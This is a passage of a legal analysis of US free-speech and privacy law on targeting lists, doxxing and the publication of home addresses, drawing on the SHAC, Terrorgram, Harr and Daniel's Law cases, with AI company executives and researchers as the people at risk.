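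The conviction of Josh Harper, who ran the Seattle branch, is the most troubling for critics of any industry. The court said that his own conduct was not illegal, and that punishing him for his political speeches alone would be unconstitutional. But it counted the speeches, his calls to Kjonaas and his local campaign as evidence that he had joined the conspiracy. He was sentenced to three years in prison. His lawyer, Peter Goldberger, accused the government of "prosecuting the loud leaders" for crimes they were not committing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute* (2009).

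Judge D. Michael Fisher dissented on the main charge and would have reversed those convictions for all the defendants. He agreed with most of the majority's reasoning about free speech and accepted that the evidence supported the stalking and telephone charges. But he argued that the 1992 law covered physical disruption of an animal business and damage to its property, while the evidence mostly showed harassment of other companies and their staff. Congress closed this gap in 2006, after the conduct in the case had ended, by extending the law to people and firms connected with an animal business. Fisher's reading of the old statute seems the better one, since a conspiracy must aim at the crime that the statute defines.

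Huntingdon also sued in California. According to the Digital Media Law Project, an appeals court there held that an injunction could stop SHAC from publishing employees' names and addresses, but not from publishing legitimate news about the company and its staff.

An AI company has the same kinds of partners as Huntingdon: investors, insurers, auditors and suppliers. Activists may lawfully urge those firms to leave, and may name them, as the boycotters in Port Gibson named shoppers. The animal enterprise law does not apply to AI laboratories, so prosecutors would have to rely on general laws against stalking, threats, computer attacks and conspiracy. They would have to prove that the organisers had agreed to crimes, which is easier when a campaign publicly counts vandalism among its achievements.

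### The Terrorgram prosecutions

The clearest recent example of prosecutors treating a list as solicitation is the case against leaders of the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network on the messaging app Telegram. In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged two of them, Dallas Humber of California and Matthew Allison of Idaho, with 15 counts, according to the Justice Department's *Leaders of Transnational Terrorist Group Charged with Soliciting Hate Crimes*. The charges included soliciting hate crimes, soliciting the murder of federal officials, and conspiring to give terrorists material support.

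The group had published "The List", which JTA's *Leaders of white supremacist group charged for urging terrorism against Jews* (2024) describes as a hit list of "high-value" targets for assassination. It included a US senator, whom the group singled out partly for being Jewish, and reportedly leaders of private companies. The murder charges, however, concerned federal officials, whom federal law specifically protects.

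This list is hard to mistake for political criticism. Prosecutors said the group also distributed instructions for making bombs, advice on carrying out attacks and praise for past killers, whom members called "saints". Readers therefore got a target, a method and a reason from the same source. White lost his case even though his site had offered much less.

Humber pleaded guilty to every charge in August 2025. Her plea agreement provided for 25 to 30 years in prison, according to Campbell (2025), *California leader of transnational white supremacist group pleads guilty in hate case*. On 17 December 2025, Judge Dena Coggins sentenced her to 30 years in prison, followed by supervision for life. Allison pleaded not guilty, and his case was still open after Humber's sentencing, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

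Prosecutors have also charged lower-level members of the network. ADL, an organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, reports that prosecutors charged Noah Lamb in July 2025 with soliciting the murder of federal officials, over his alleged work on the hit list. Another member, Alexander Lightner, received a 51-month prison sentence in June 2025, but for possessing an unregistered firearm.

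The plea of a third defendant, Iacoviello, is more relevant to private people. Briefly's *Alleged white supremacist terrorist pleads guilty to targeting man* reports that he admitted conspiring with Humber and Allison and posting about someone who made pornography. According to his plea agreement, Terrorgram users wrote "(REDACTS)" to mean "murder", for some deniability. A code word like this is more likely to help prosecutors than the person who wrote it, because it suggests that he knew what he was asking for. Iacoviello was due to be sentenced in March 2026.

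The Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* says that Humber and the group inspired or guided people who killed two at an LGBT bar in Slovakia and four at schools in Brazil, as well as a man who stabbed five people outside a mosque in Turkey. The evidence for guidance is strongest in the Slovak case, since GNET reports that the gunman and Humber often communicated online. None of these victims was on "The List". The closest cases are a plot in Wisconsin to assassinate a federal official and an attempt to assassinate an Australian official, but the department does not say that either attacker chose his target from the list. Because Humber pleaded guilty, no jury has decided how far the First Amendment protects any of the group's publications.

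### Speech that helps other people commit crimes

Publishing a bare list of addresses, with no request to break the law and no history of violent posts, is not one of these offences unless the author has agreed with others to commit a crime. The list could still help a killer. "Crime-Facilitating Speech", a 2005 Stanford Law Review article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, gave this problem its usual name. The category includes chemistry textbooks, novels with realistic crimes and news reports that name a witness. Almost all such speech is also useful to lawful readers, and the author can rarely tell which readers are criminals.

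Volokh argued that the First Amendment should generally protect such speech, with three exceptions. The government could punish someone who gives information to particular people, knowing that they are likely to use it for a crime. It could punish the few kinds of speech that have almost no lawful use. And it could restrict information that might cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. On this view, the First Amendment would not protect a man who gives an executive's address to a friend who has talked about killing that executive, but it would generally protect someone who posts the address publicly, because other readers might use it to write a letter or organise a lawful protest.

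The main alternative is to punish publishers who intend to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its early request to end the case, that it had intended to help criminals. The Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, and the publisher later settled. In 2002 Justice Stevens, who had written the boycott opinion, suggested that the imminence requirement might not suit speech that "performs a teaching function". Congress took the same approach in 1999, when it made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions if the distributor intends, or knows that the recipient intends, a federal crime of violence.

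Volokh replies that intent is a poor way to separate dangerous publications from valuable ones. An executive's address is equally useful to a killer whether the publisher hates the executive or is a data broker who has never heard of him. Jurors will usually have to infer intent from the publisher's opinions, so the harshest critics of AI companies would face the greatest risk of a wrongful conviction. Many of these critics would stay silent even if a jury would have acquitted them.

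His argument is more persuasive for chemistry textbooks than for home addresses. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who has responded to Volokh's earlier work on privacy and free speech, argues that some true facts about people contribute little to public debate and that disclosing them can put people in danger. A reader can judge whether an AI executive is reckless without knowing where the executive lives. But an address can be useful to lawful critics, because demonstrators picket homes and the Third Circuit accepted that organising such protests can be lawful.

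*Hansen* gives some support to an intent test, because Barrett's definition of facilitation requires the speaker to intend to further an offence. But her definition also requires that the offence actually happen, and she was interpreting an immigration statute. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the government may punish someone who publishes a person's real address in the hope that an unknown reader will use it to commit murder.

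## Is a list of executives without addresses protected?

A list that accuses executives but leaves out their addresses is very likely protected speech, even if its author openly admires a man who has just killed another executive. The most direct authority is *Harr v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over a deck of playing cards called "Most Wanted CEOs". On 18 May 2026, Judge Hector Gonzalez, a federal trial judge in Brooklyn, held that the cards were neither a true threat nor incitement. The cards' creator still lost the case because the judge found that the police commissioner had not violated his rights by condemning the cards.

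### The cards and the reaction to them

James Harr runs Comrade Workwear, an online shop selling socialist clothing. On 14 December 2024, ten days after the killing of Brian Thompson, he announced a deck of "most-wanted CEOs" playing cards in a video. He took the idea from cards the Defense Department made in 2003 to help troops recognise members of Saddam Hussein's government. Each suit covered a group of industries, and Harr assigned diamonds to "tech and finance and media", according to Fox Business' *Socialist fashion brand to launch 'most-wanted CEOs' playing cards*. One side of each card had an executive's photograph, name and company, with a QR code linking to a page on why the executive was "evil". The other side had a human silhouette of the kind used as a shooting-range target. Harr left out addresses and contact details, though one follower asked whether he would include them.

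In other, harsher posts, he called the killing "good news" and the killer his hero. He also posted that "the CEO must die", with a caption explaining that he meant "the structure of capitalism must be broken". New York City's lawyers later argued that some of his statements encouraged his followers to "do more" to find out where another healthcare chief executive lived. But in one video Harr told viewers that no number of dead chief executives would "change the nature of capitalism".

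On 15 December, the New York Post reported that Harr had called online for executives' deaths (Nesi 2024, *Socialist clothing company founder creating disturbing ‘most wanted CEOs’ playing cards*). The article included his denial that the cards were a call to violence, but showed the "CEO must die" post without the caption. The next day, the Post put the cards on its front page, calling them a "twisted card game to hunt down CEOs".

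That morning police officers went to Harr's home and spoke to his fiancée, then questioned him at work about whether he had violent intentions or ties to extremist groups. They did not indicate that he had broken the law, according to the digital rights group EFF. On 17 December, at a press conference about Mangione's indictment, the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, described the cards as showing "most wanted CEOs to be targeted for assassination", according to the transcript in Rev's *UnitedHealthcare CEO Killing Press Conference*.

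Instagram, TikTok and YouTube closed Harr's accounts. Shopify shut his online store for "offensive content" and told him that its banking partners had made the decision. PayPal stopped processing his payments. About two months later, police served a warrant on a FedEx facility and seized all the preordered decks. Harr sued the city, Tisch and the New York Post, but later dropped his claims against the newspaper.

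### Why the cards were not a threat or incitement

*Court Rejects First Amendment Claims Against NYPD Commissioner*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh in *Reason*, quotes the ruling at length. Gonzalez decided that no reasonable person who knew the context would take Harr's words as a serious threat, so he did not need to consider whether Harr had been reckless.

He found that the cards contained public information and criticism of companies, and conveyed nothing about what Harr himself meant to do. They were "suggestive" at most, and Harr's disclaimers cancelled out any suggestion of violence. Calling Thompson's killer a hero, however coarse, was not a threat.

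Judge Gonzalez held that "the CEO must die" referred to a type of executive, not a particular person, and that the caption made the point about capitalism clear. This is less convincing than the rest of his reasoning, because the cards named executives, and a reader who saw both the slogan and the cards could conclude that Harr wanted those executives dead. His better argument was that he found no serious statement that Harr intended to hurt anyone, even when he considered the cards and all the posts together.

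The statements about finding another executive's home were probably the most dangerous thing Harr published, because they concerned one person and a practical step towards reaching that person. Gonzalez thought the city's argument that the statements expressed violent intent was "far too speculative". He added that incitement might have been a stronger argument but would also have failed, because nothing suggested that Harr's words were intended and likely to produce imminent disorder.

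Other decks support his reading of the format. EFF found a "Covid's Most Wanted" deck featuring Bill Gates and Anthony Fauci for sale through Shopify, and noted that another company had produced "Wall Street Most Wanted" cards in 2003. Some listings for Covid decks included phone numbers and email addresses, according to Gizmodo's *‘Most Wanted CEO’ Playing Cards Get User Banned From Most Platforms*. Americans have seen enough of these decks to know that their sellers are usually making a political joke. The argument against this reading is that Harr released his cards while New Yorkers were still reacting to a murder, and that he praised the murderer.

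Some posters that appeared in Manhattan that month would be harder to defend. Fortune (2024) reported that they showed executives' pictures with a warning that chief executives "should not feel safe" and the words "deny", "defend" and "depose", which police sources said matched those on the shell casings from the shooting. Others had an X over Thompson's face, according to Fox 5 New York's *NYPD condemns support for accused CEO killer Luigi Mangione amid online threats*. Like the Nuremberg Files, which crossed out the names of murdered doctors, these posters used a real killing to frighten people in the same line of work. The posters had no addresses, so a list without addresses is not automatically protected.

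### Why the commissioner's criticism was not retaliation

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for protected speech. To win on that ground, Harr had to show that Tisch took an "adverse action" against him because of what he had said. An adverse action is one that would deter a similarly placed person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking.

Gonzalez held that even harsh criticism does not meet that test. Tisch had responded to Harr's speech with her own, and officials have First Amendment rights too. Gonzalez reasoned that if her remarks counted as punishment, Harr could use the courts to silence someone whose views he disliked. Under this rule, a mayor or senator who calls a campaign against AI companies dangerous does not violate the critics' rights.

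Criticism from a police commissioner carries more weight than criticism from most people, though. Her officers had questioned Harr the day before, and her audience could easily have taken her remarks as a sign that he was a suspect. Still, the judge was right to look for more than disapproval, such as a threat to use official power.

Harr also blamed Tisch for the account closures. Gonzalez found this implausible, partly because Instagram had banned Harr's main account the day before Tisch spoke. (Gizmodo reported that the bans followed the press conference, but only some of them did.) Harr did not allege that anyone had told the platforms to remove him, or even that the platforms knew about Tisch's remarks. Harr himself said the companies had cited their own policies or decisions by banking partners, including Mastercard and Visa. A court can rule differently when officials press a company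 directly. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) describes *Rosado v. Bondi*, in which a judge found that federal officials had likely coerced Facebook and Apple into removing a group and an app about immigration officers.

The seizure hurt Harr much more than the press conference did, because it took away the cards themselves. The judge held that the link between Harr's speech, Tisch and the seizure was too speculative to support the retaliation claim. That does not mean the police had a good reason to take a shipment of cards the same judge considered protected speech.

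### Why her description was "substantially true"

Harr also argued that Tisch had defamed him. Defamation by an official does not by itself violate the Constitution, so he had to show both that she had defamed him and that the state had imposed a further burden on him or changed his legal status. Gonzalez decided that Harr had not plausibly alleged defamation.

Harr said that Tisch had called the cards a "hit list", but Judge Gonzalez reviewed the whole press conference and found that she never used the phrase. She did attribute the cards to "extreme activists", which Gonzalez treated as an insult and therefore an opinion. He added that the description was substantially true, since Harr called himself an activist. Tisch's phrase about a "lawless violent mob" was also opinion.

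Tisch's claim that the cards showed executives "to be targeted for assassination" was harder to defend, because Harr had publicly denied it. But under New York law a statement is not defamatory if its gist is true, even if some details are wrong. Gonzalez pointed to the military deck that inspired the cards, the shooting-range imagery and the Post's coverage, and concluded that "an individual could arrive at the same conclusion Commissioner Tisch did". She did not have to mention the disclaimers.

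This seems to contradict the first part of the ruling. If it is substantially true that the cards marked people for assassination, it is odd that no reasonable person could see them as a threat. The two findings can be reconciled because a true threat must convey that the speaker intends violence, while Tisch's description could be roughly accurate if Harr was only suggesting that someone else might shoot these executives. Judge Kozinski drew the same distinction in his dissent over the posters of abortion doctors. Still, Gonzalez relied heavily on the disclaimers to decide what the cards meant, but gave them very little weight when deciding whether Tisch had described them fairly. His defamation ruling would have been more convincing if he had based it mainly on officials' freedom to give their opinion of a provocative product.

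The same principles protect people who make lists. Calling an AI executive "evil" or "reckless" is usually opinion, and a critic who gets a small detail wrong has a defence if the gist of the accusation is true. The supporting page, such as the one behind Harr's QR codes, carries more legal risk. If it falsely stated that an executive had hidden a particular safety test, the executive could sue. To win, a well-known executive would normally have to prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was.

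### How far the ruling reaches

*Harr* is one trial judge's decision, so other courts can disagree with it. Gonzalez was ruling on the city's motion to dismiss, which required him to accept Harr's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in Harr's favour. In a criminal case, the same rule would help the government. Judge Frizzell accepted the allegations in the indictment when he let a jury decide whether posts about shooting immigration agents were threats. A prosecutor with private messages showing that Harr wanted readers to attack the people on the cards would have a case that Gonzalez did not consider.

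Harr's defeat also weakens the ruling as a precedent for other list makers. Because Gonzalez found no adverse action, he could have dismissed the retaliation claim without deciding whether the cards were protected, and an appeals court could uphold the dismissal for that reason alone. Because the city won, it normally could not appeal just to challenge what the judge wrote about threats.

He also did not consider whether the cards might be solicitation, presumably because nobody had raised it, as Volokh remarked in Reason. The argument would probably fail on the known facts about Harr. William White, who published a juror's address, had repeatedly urged or endorsed killing people he described as enemies, while Harr publicly said that he was not suggesting anyone should cause physical harm. Solicitation would be much easier to argue if a follower answered the call to "do more" by posting an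 executive's address and Harr then offered encouragement.

Gonzalez's reasoning would protect a deck devoted entirely to AI company leaders if it used public information, criticised their work and left out addresses. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home probably would not change that, because Harr's deck came out less than two weeks after a murder. Adding the executives' home addresses would remove one of the facts that made Harr's cards look harmless, but it would not automatically make the deck a threat.

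### People accused of celebrating Charlie Kirk's death

Private people are less able than chief executives to respond when a list names them. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025, an anonymous website called "Expose Charlie's Murderers" began collecting the names and employers of people it accused of celebrating his death. Other activists did the same on social media. Some of the people named lost their jobs.

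Such a site has much the same First Amendment protection as Harr's cards. The Supreme Court protected the publication of shoppers' names during the Mississippi boycott, even though the purpose was to shame them and some suffered violence. Nobody would take the site's title to mean that hundreds of strangers had literally committed murder. An entry falsely stating that a particular nurse celebrated the killing is different, because it is a factual claim that could get the nurse fired. Private people can also sue for defamation more easily than famous executives, because they generally do not have to prove that the author knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

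Several people who lost public jobs sued their employers. The First Amendment binds public employers, and a dismissal is plainly an adverse action, unlike a speech at a press conference. Michael Hook, an art professor at the University of South Dakota, had called Kirk a "hate spreading Nazi" on Facebook, and state politicians demanded his dismissal. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered the university to reinstate him temporarily, and it then dropped its attempt to dismiss him.

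Vice President JD Vance urged Kirk's supporters to call the employers of people who had celebrated the killing. Under the reasoning in *Harr*, someone who lost a job after such a call would have little chance of holding Vance responsible without evidence that he had put official pressure on that employer.

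## Can the law keep home addresses out of public view?

American law can make home addresses harder to find, but it can seldom punish someone who lawfully learns a true address and publishes it. Many states do restrict publishing the addresses of judges, police officers and other officials, though courts disagree about whether those restrictions are constitutional. The main restrictions don't cover AI company executives and researchers, who have to rely on narrow doxxing laws that anyone can use and, in California, on a right to make data brokers delete records about them.

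### True information, lawfully obtained

The basic rule comes from cases about the press. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers named a 14-year-old accused of killing a classmate. State law made it a crime to publish the name without a court's permission. Reporters learned the name by asking witnesses, the police and a prosecutor. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance, unless the punishment serves a state interest "of the highest order".

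In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name from an uncensored report that a sheriff's department had left in its press room. A man then phoned the victim's mother and threatened to rape the victim again, and the victim moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000 under a Florida law against publishing victims' names. The Supreme Court reversed because Florida could have kept the name out of the report, and because its law covered only the mass media and made publishers liable without any inquiry into fault. But the Court declined to hold that truthful publication is always protected.

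In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone illegally recorded a phone call in which a Pennsylvania teachers' union leader talked about going to school board members' homes to "blow off their front porches". A radio host who had no part in the recording played it on air. The Court protected him by six votes to three, although two of the six, Justices Breyer and O'Connor, stressed how narrow the ruling was.

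This rule is hard to apply to home addresses. An address is usually true and lawfully obtained, but it seldom tells readers anything about a public question. If a judge asks whether the address itself matters to the public, the answer will often be no, and the state has more room to restrict its publication. If the judge asks whether the article around it concerns the public, as the Supreme Court did in *Florida Star*, the First Amendment will cover almost any address on a political page. A page accusing ten AI executives of gambling with public safety is clearly about a public matter.

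### Address bans that courts struck down

Three federal trial judges have ruled against laws that banned the publication of officials' addresses. Washington State passed its law after William Sheehan put police officers' home addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers on a website. Although the ban applied only to people who meant to harm or intimidate, Judge John Coughenour held it unconstitutional in *Sheehan v. Gregoire* (2003). He reasoned that the details were not threats in themselves, that people could use them for lawful purposes such as a peaceful picket, and that the government could not put information into public records and then punish someone for collecting it.

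Florida made it a crime to publish a police officer's address maliciously and with intent to intimidate. Tallahassee police arrested Robert Brayshaw after he posted an officer's address on a website for rating the police, along with complaints about her conduct. After the prosecution failed, he sued, and a federal judge struck down the statute in *Brayshaw v. City of Tallahassee* (2010).

*Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017) concerned something much closer to a targeting list. In 2016 a California blogger who called himself Publius protested the state's plan to collect ammunition buyers' details by publishing a "tyrant registry" with the names, home addresses and phone numbers of 40 legislators who had voted for gun control. Some of them received threatening messages. A California law let officials demand in writing that a website remove their addresses, and the legislature's lawyer used it to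 get the post taken down. The judge barred the state from enforcing the law against Publius while the case continued, finding that the addresses had become part of a political protest and that the law was too broad because it applied even to addresses anyone could find elsewhere.

These rulings weaken the most common defence of address bans, that they punish only people who mean harm. The Washington and Florida laws both required a bad purpose, so both are open to Eugene Volokh's objection to intent tests, that an address is equally useful to a killer whoever posts it. A state could plausibly reply that a hostile page attracts hostile readers, but none of the three judges accepted that a true address becomes punishable because the publisher dislikes the person who lives there. The rulings are trial court decisions, so they do not bind other judges.

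### Daniel's Law and the journalist

In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her house to kill her. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and seriously wounded her husband. He had found her address online and added it to a dossier. That November, New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which covers current and former judges, prosecutors and law enforcement officers. It now also covers child protective investigators, as well as relatives who live with any of these officials.

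A publisher has no duty under the law until a covered person, or someone authorised to act for them, sends written notice. The publisher then has ten business days to stop disclosing the home address or unpublished phone number. If it does not, the covered person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and for punitive damages if the publisher acted recklessly or wilfully. Reckless or deliberate violations can also be crimes.

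Charles Kratovil, who edits the news site New Brunswick Today, challenged Daniel's Law after learning that the city's police director, Anthony Caputo, was registered to vote in Cape May, two hours' drive away. Kratovil was working on a story suggesting that Caputo lived too far from the city to do his job. An election office sent him a voter record with the address blacked out, then a complete copy, which the city says was a mistake. In May 2023 he gave copies of the record to city council members, and Caputo sent him a notice under the law. Nobody sued or charged Kratovil, but he said the notice made him fear prosecution.

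In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted most of Kratovil's argument but ruled against him. The justices agreed that the address was true, lawfully obtained, and related to a matter of public concern because the story was. But they held unanimously that the state's interest in protecting these officials was of the highest order and that the law was narrow enough. It protected a few groups at particular risk, covered only two kinds of information, and applied only after notice. Unlike the laws in *Daily Mail* and *Florida Star*, it also applied to every kind of publisher.

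Kratovil's readers lost little from the decision, because he could still report that the police director lived in Cape May, and the story was about how far away he lived. The precedent is more worrying. First Amendment Watch's *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* page includes the criticism that the court kept a journalist from reporting a newsworthy truth he had learned from the government itself. In *Florida Star*, a similar official mistake counted against the state. A court could reasonably treat a house number differently from a woman's name in a crime report, but a journalist who receives a public record should not have to guess whether the clerk was supposed to send it.

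### The Atlas lawsuits

Most of the litigation over Daniel's Law involves companies that handle addresses in bulk. Atlas Data Privacy Corporation runs a service through which covered people send removal notices, and it recommends which companies to contact and supplies the wording. Users can transfer their legal claims to Atlas, which then sues in its own name. Atlas filed more than 150 lawsuits in January and February 2024 alone, according to Mondaq's *Daniel's Law Update*. The defendants include people-search sites, the property site Zillow, Thomson Reuters and groups that publish voter records.

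Atlas says it holds the claims of more than 19,000 people. If each proved one violation against a single company, that company would owe at least $19 million. Critics see the litigation as a business that profits from missed deadlines. But several police and corrections officers are also suing for themselves, alleging that people stalked them at home or threatened them or their families. At least two say the person who did this found their address through a data broker.

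Every federal trial judge in New Jersey withdrew from the cases, so Judge Harvey Bartle of Pennsylvania heard them, and in 2024 he refused to dismiss them. He agreed with the companies that the law restricts speech because of its content, and courts usually apply their strictest constitutional test to such laws. But he treated it as a privacy law and applied a more lenient test drawn from *Florida Star*, reasoning that officials' addresses are generally not matters of public significance. The law does not specify whether a company must be at fault to owe damages. Bartle thought liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional, so he read the law as requiring negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

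The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, which asked New Jersey's highest court what the law required. Both sides argued against their apparent interests. The companies wanted the strictest reading of their duties because it would make the law easier to strike down. Atlas and the state attorney general wanted a more forgiving reading, under which companies would have to pay only if they had been careless. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey suggested a standard of fault higher than negligence to avoid constitutional problems.

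On 12 August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that a covered person doesn't have to prove any fault to win actual damages. The next clause of the law requires wilful or reckless conduct for punitive damages, so Justice Fabiana Pierre-Louis, writing for the court, inferred that legislators had deliberately left a fault requirement out of this one. The original law had also contained a "reasonable person" test, which the legislature deleted in 2022 when it added the ten-day deadline. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, which remained a question for the Third Circuit.

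The companies' strategy may well work. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reports that First Amendment specialists think the ruling has probably doomed the law. Judge Bartle had upheld it partly because he read it to require fault, but the state's highest court has now said it does not, and the U.S. Supreme Court objected to automatic liability in *Florida Star*. The Third Circuit had already warned that the law might chill speech it does not cover, which "may make parts of it unconstitutional" unless it requires some state of mind.

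The best argument for the law is that the notice makes a separate fault requirement less necessary. A company that has received a letter, had ten business days to respond and still publishes a police officer's address is seldom blameless. Pierre-Louis declined to treat the notice as an implied negligence requirement, but she was interpreting a statute, and the Third Circuit could still find that notice protects speakers enough. However, a company can miss a deadline for reasons it can't control, such as a natural disaster, which was Bartle's example. A local newspaper that loses one letter would also owe damages. A fault requirement would protect publishers like that without weakening the officers' protection much.

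State Senator Gordon Johnson introduced an amendment to New Jersey's Daniel's Law in November 2025 in response to the wave of lawsuits, according to *Recent Developments in Daniel’s Law Could Shape the Future of Data Privacy* (2025). The Third Circuit is considering a constitutional challenge to the law and had not ruled by late October 2026. It has refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the meantime, Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports.

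### West Virginia's version

In August 2025 a federal judge, Michael Urbanski, held that the damages provision of a broader West Virginia law was unconstitutional. The provision let officials sue for at least $1,000 per violation, without first asking for the address to be removed, if a reasonable person would believe that disclosing it exposed someone to harassment or harm. Retired police officer Michael Jackson and others had sued Whitepages, Thomson Reuters and other companies under the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025) excerpts the opinion.

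Urbanski accepted that protecting officials from violence is a compelling interest, but he applied the strictest test and found the law far broader than necessary. The federal statute and the laws of at least nine states require notice before an official can sue for damages. West Virginia's law did not, and it also didn't require that a publisher know whose address it was. A site with data on millions of people cannot identify everyone who ever worked as a police officer in West Virginia, so it would have to remove other people's details to be safe. The law also had a separate procedure for requesting removal, which Urbanski left in place and which showed that a narrower method was available.

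Urbanski also rejected the argument that the law merely regulated commerce. Jackson's lawyers had noted that people-search sites post addresses to attract customers and sell advertising. The judge replied that the same is true of The New York Times. His reasoning seriously weakens any defence of address laws as limits on commercial sale, because newspapers also publish facts for money.

The Fourth Circuit affirmed Urbanski's ruling on 27 October 2026. Smalley, in *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (2026), called the decision a significant win for data brokers and reported that it could influence the New Jersey case. It doesn't decide that case, and Urbanski considered New Jersey's law more narrowly tailored, mainly because of its notice requirement.

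Press groups had supported the companies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) objected that West Virginia's law had no exemption for news reporting and could discourage journalists even when an address was central to a story about an official's conduct. An address can be central in a dispute over whether a politician lives in the district he represents, for example. Most states' attorneys general have taken the other side in the New Jersey litigation, arguing that threats against judges have made such laws more necessary. Both concerns are legitimate, and a law limited to exact addresses, with notice, a fault requirement and an exception for reporting, would largely meet both.

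### Who the special laws leave out

A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 119, forbids publishing the home address, personal phone number or certain other details of a covered person with intent to threaten or intimidate them, or to incite a violent crime against them. It also forbids publishing these details with the intent and knowledge that others will use them for those purposes. The maximum prison sentence is five years. The published text need not contain an explicit threat, so the law could cover a bare list of addresses if prosecutors had strong evidence of the publisher's intent.

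However, it mainly covers federal officers and employees, jurors and witnesses in federal courts, informants, and state or local officers who help with federal criminal investigations. It protects an AI evaluator at the Commerce Department but not one who does the same work at OpenAI. An executive who testified in a federal trial, such as one over the April firebombing, might gain some protection, but only as a witness. The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 2022, protects federal judges and their families.

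Legislators have mostly extended these laws to other public servants. New Jersey began with law enforcement officers, added judges and prosecutors after Anderl's murder, and later added child protective investigators. West Virginia included public defenders. The Minnesota shootings gave state legislators a reason to seek similar protection for themselves. The Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced in 2025, would make it a crime to publish even a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation.

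Extending Daniel's Law to AI executives would be harder to defend. New Jersey's court upheld the law partly because it covered a few groups of officials and let them perform public duties without fear. AI executives perform no public duty in that sense, although the state has a strong interest in preventing murder. A law that protected them but not the activists who criticise them would also favour one side of a political dispute. A legislature could avoid this by protecting everyone, but newspapers and websites would then have to remove any address on request, which would burden far more speech.

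Limiting what the government releases is legally safer because, as Urbanski noted, rules against disclosing addresses in public records do not target private speech. California's Safe at Home programme already gives stalking victims and reproductive health workers a substitute address to use in public records, and the state could extend it to AI staff who have received credible threats. Extending it would not remove addresses from lists already published, but it could keep new addresses out of the records people use to make such lists.

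### Doxxing laws that anyone can use

Some state laws protect any victim, whatever their job. California Penal Code section 653.2 makes it a misdemeanour to distribute someone's personal details electronically, without consent, with intent to put them in reasonable fear for their own or their family's safety. The publisher must also aim to *imminently* cause unwanted physical contact, injury or harassment by a third party, and the publication must be likely to produce that result. The maximum sentence is a year in jail.

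Since January 2025, victims in California have also been able to sue under a 2024 law that uses much the same definition. A successful plaintiff can recover financial losses, compensation for distress, punitive damages and legal fees, or choose statutory damages of between $1,500 and $30,000. A researcher who has received 200 abusive messages can therefore sue without waiting for a prosecutor, who may not have time for the case.

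These laws cover conduct that the solicitation cases do not. In William White's case, the Seventh Circuit held that wanting strangers to harass a juror by phone or online was not solicitation of a violent crime. In California, someone who posts a researcher's phone number so that a crowd will harass the researcher that evening could be liable under both the civil and criminal laws, even if nobody wanted violence.

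The word "imminently" is the main obstacle for a person on a targeting list. It brings the law close to the incitement test, which improves the law's chances in a constitutional challenge, but it also excludes much of what people on such lists fear. A bare list of addresses on the web would usually fall outside the law, as it falls outside incitement, even if its author hopes someone will use it one day.

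Illinois took a different approach in its Civil Liability for Doxing Act, which took effect in 2024. A plaintiff must show that the publisher intended others to use the information to harm or harass, and knew or recklessly disregarded that death, injury or stalking was reasonably likely. The publication must also have caused harm, such as significant financial loss, emotional distress, fear of serious injury, or a substantial disruption of the victim's life. The act does not require the harm to be imminent, so it suits a permanent web page much better than a law that does. A researcher who had to move house after appearing on a hostile list would have a plausible claim if they could prove the publisher's intent.

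Few courts have tested these laws against the First Amendment. One defense treats doxxing as a form of true threat, since California's law requires intent to cause fear, which is more than the recklessness that *Counterman* demands. But Judge Kozinski's point about the posters of abortion doctors was that a statement is not a threat if the violence would come from people unconnected to the speaker, and this applies even more strongly to a web page that contains no hostile words. Judges may accept Illinois's law more easily because it requires harm, which limits it to cases where publication has done damage. That does not fully answer *Sheehan*, where a requirement of bad intent did not satisfy the judge.

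Civil liberties groups also worry about who will use such laws. A police officer could sue a protester who posts the officer's name and badge number, and an executive with good lawyers could sue a small campaign group that publishes a map for a lawful picket. The group would probably win, because a picket is not legally harassment, but it might not be able to afford the defense. California, like many states, has a procedure for dismissing weak lawsuits over public speech early, which reduces this danger but does not remove it.

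### Making data brokers delete addresses

Data brokers sell addresses without the hostility that a doxxing claim requires. California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, regulates them directly. The state privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026. With one free request, a California resident can tell more than 600 active brokers to delete the resident's personal data and stop selling it, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

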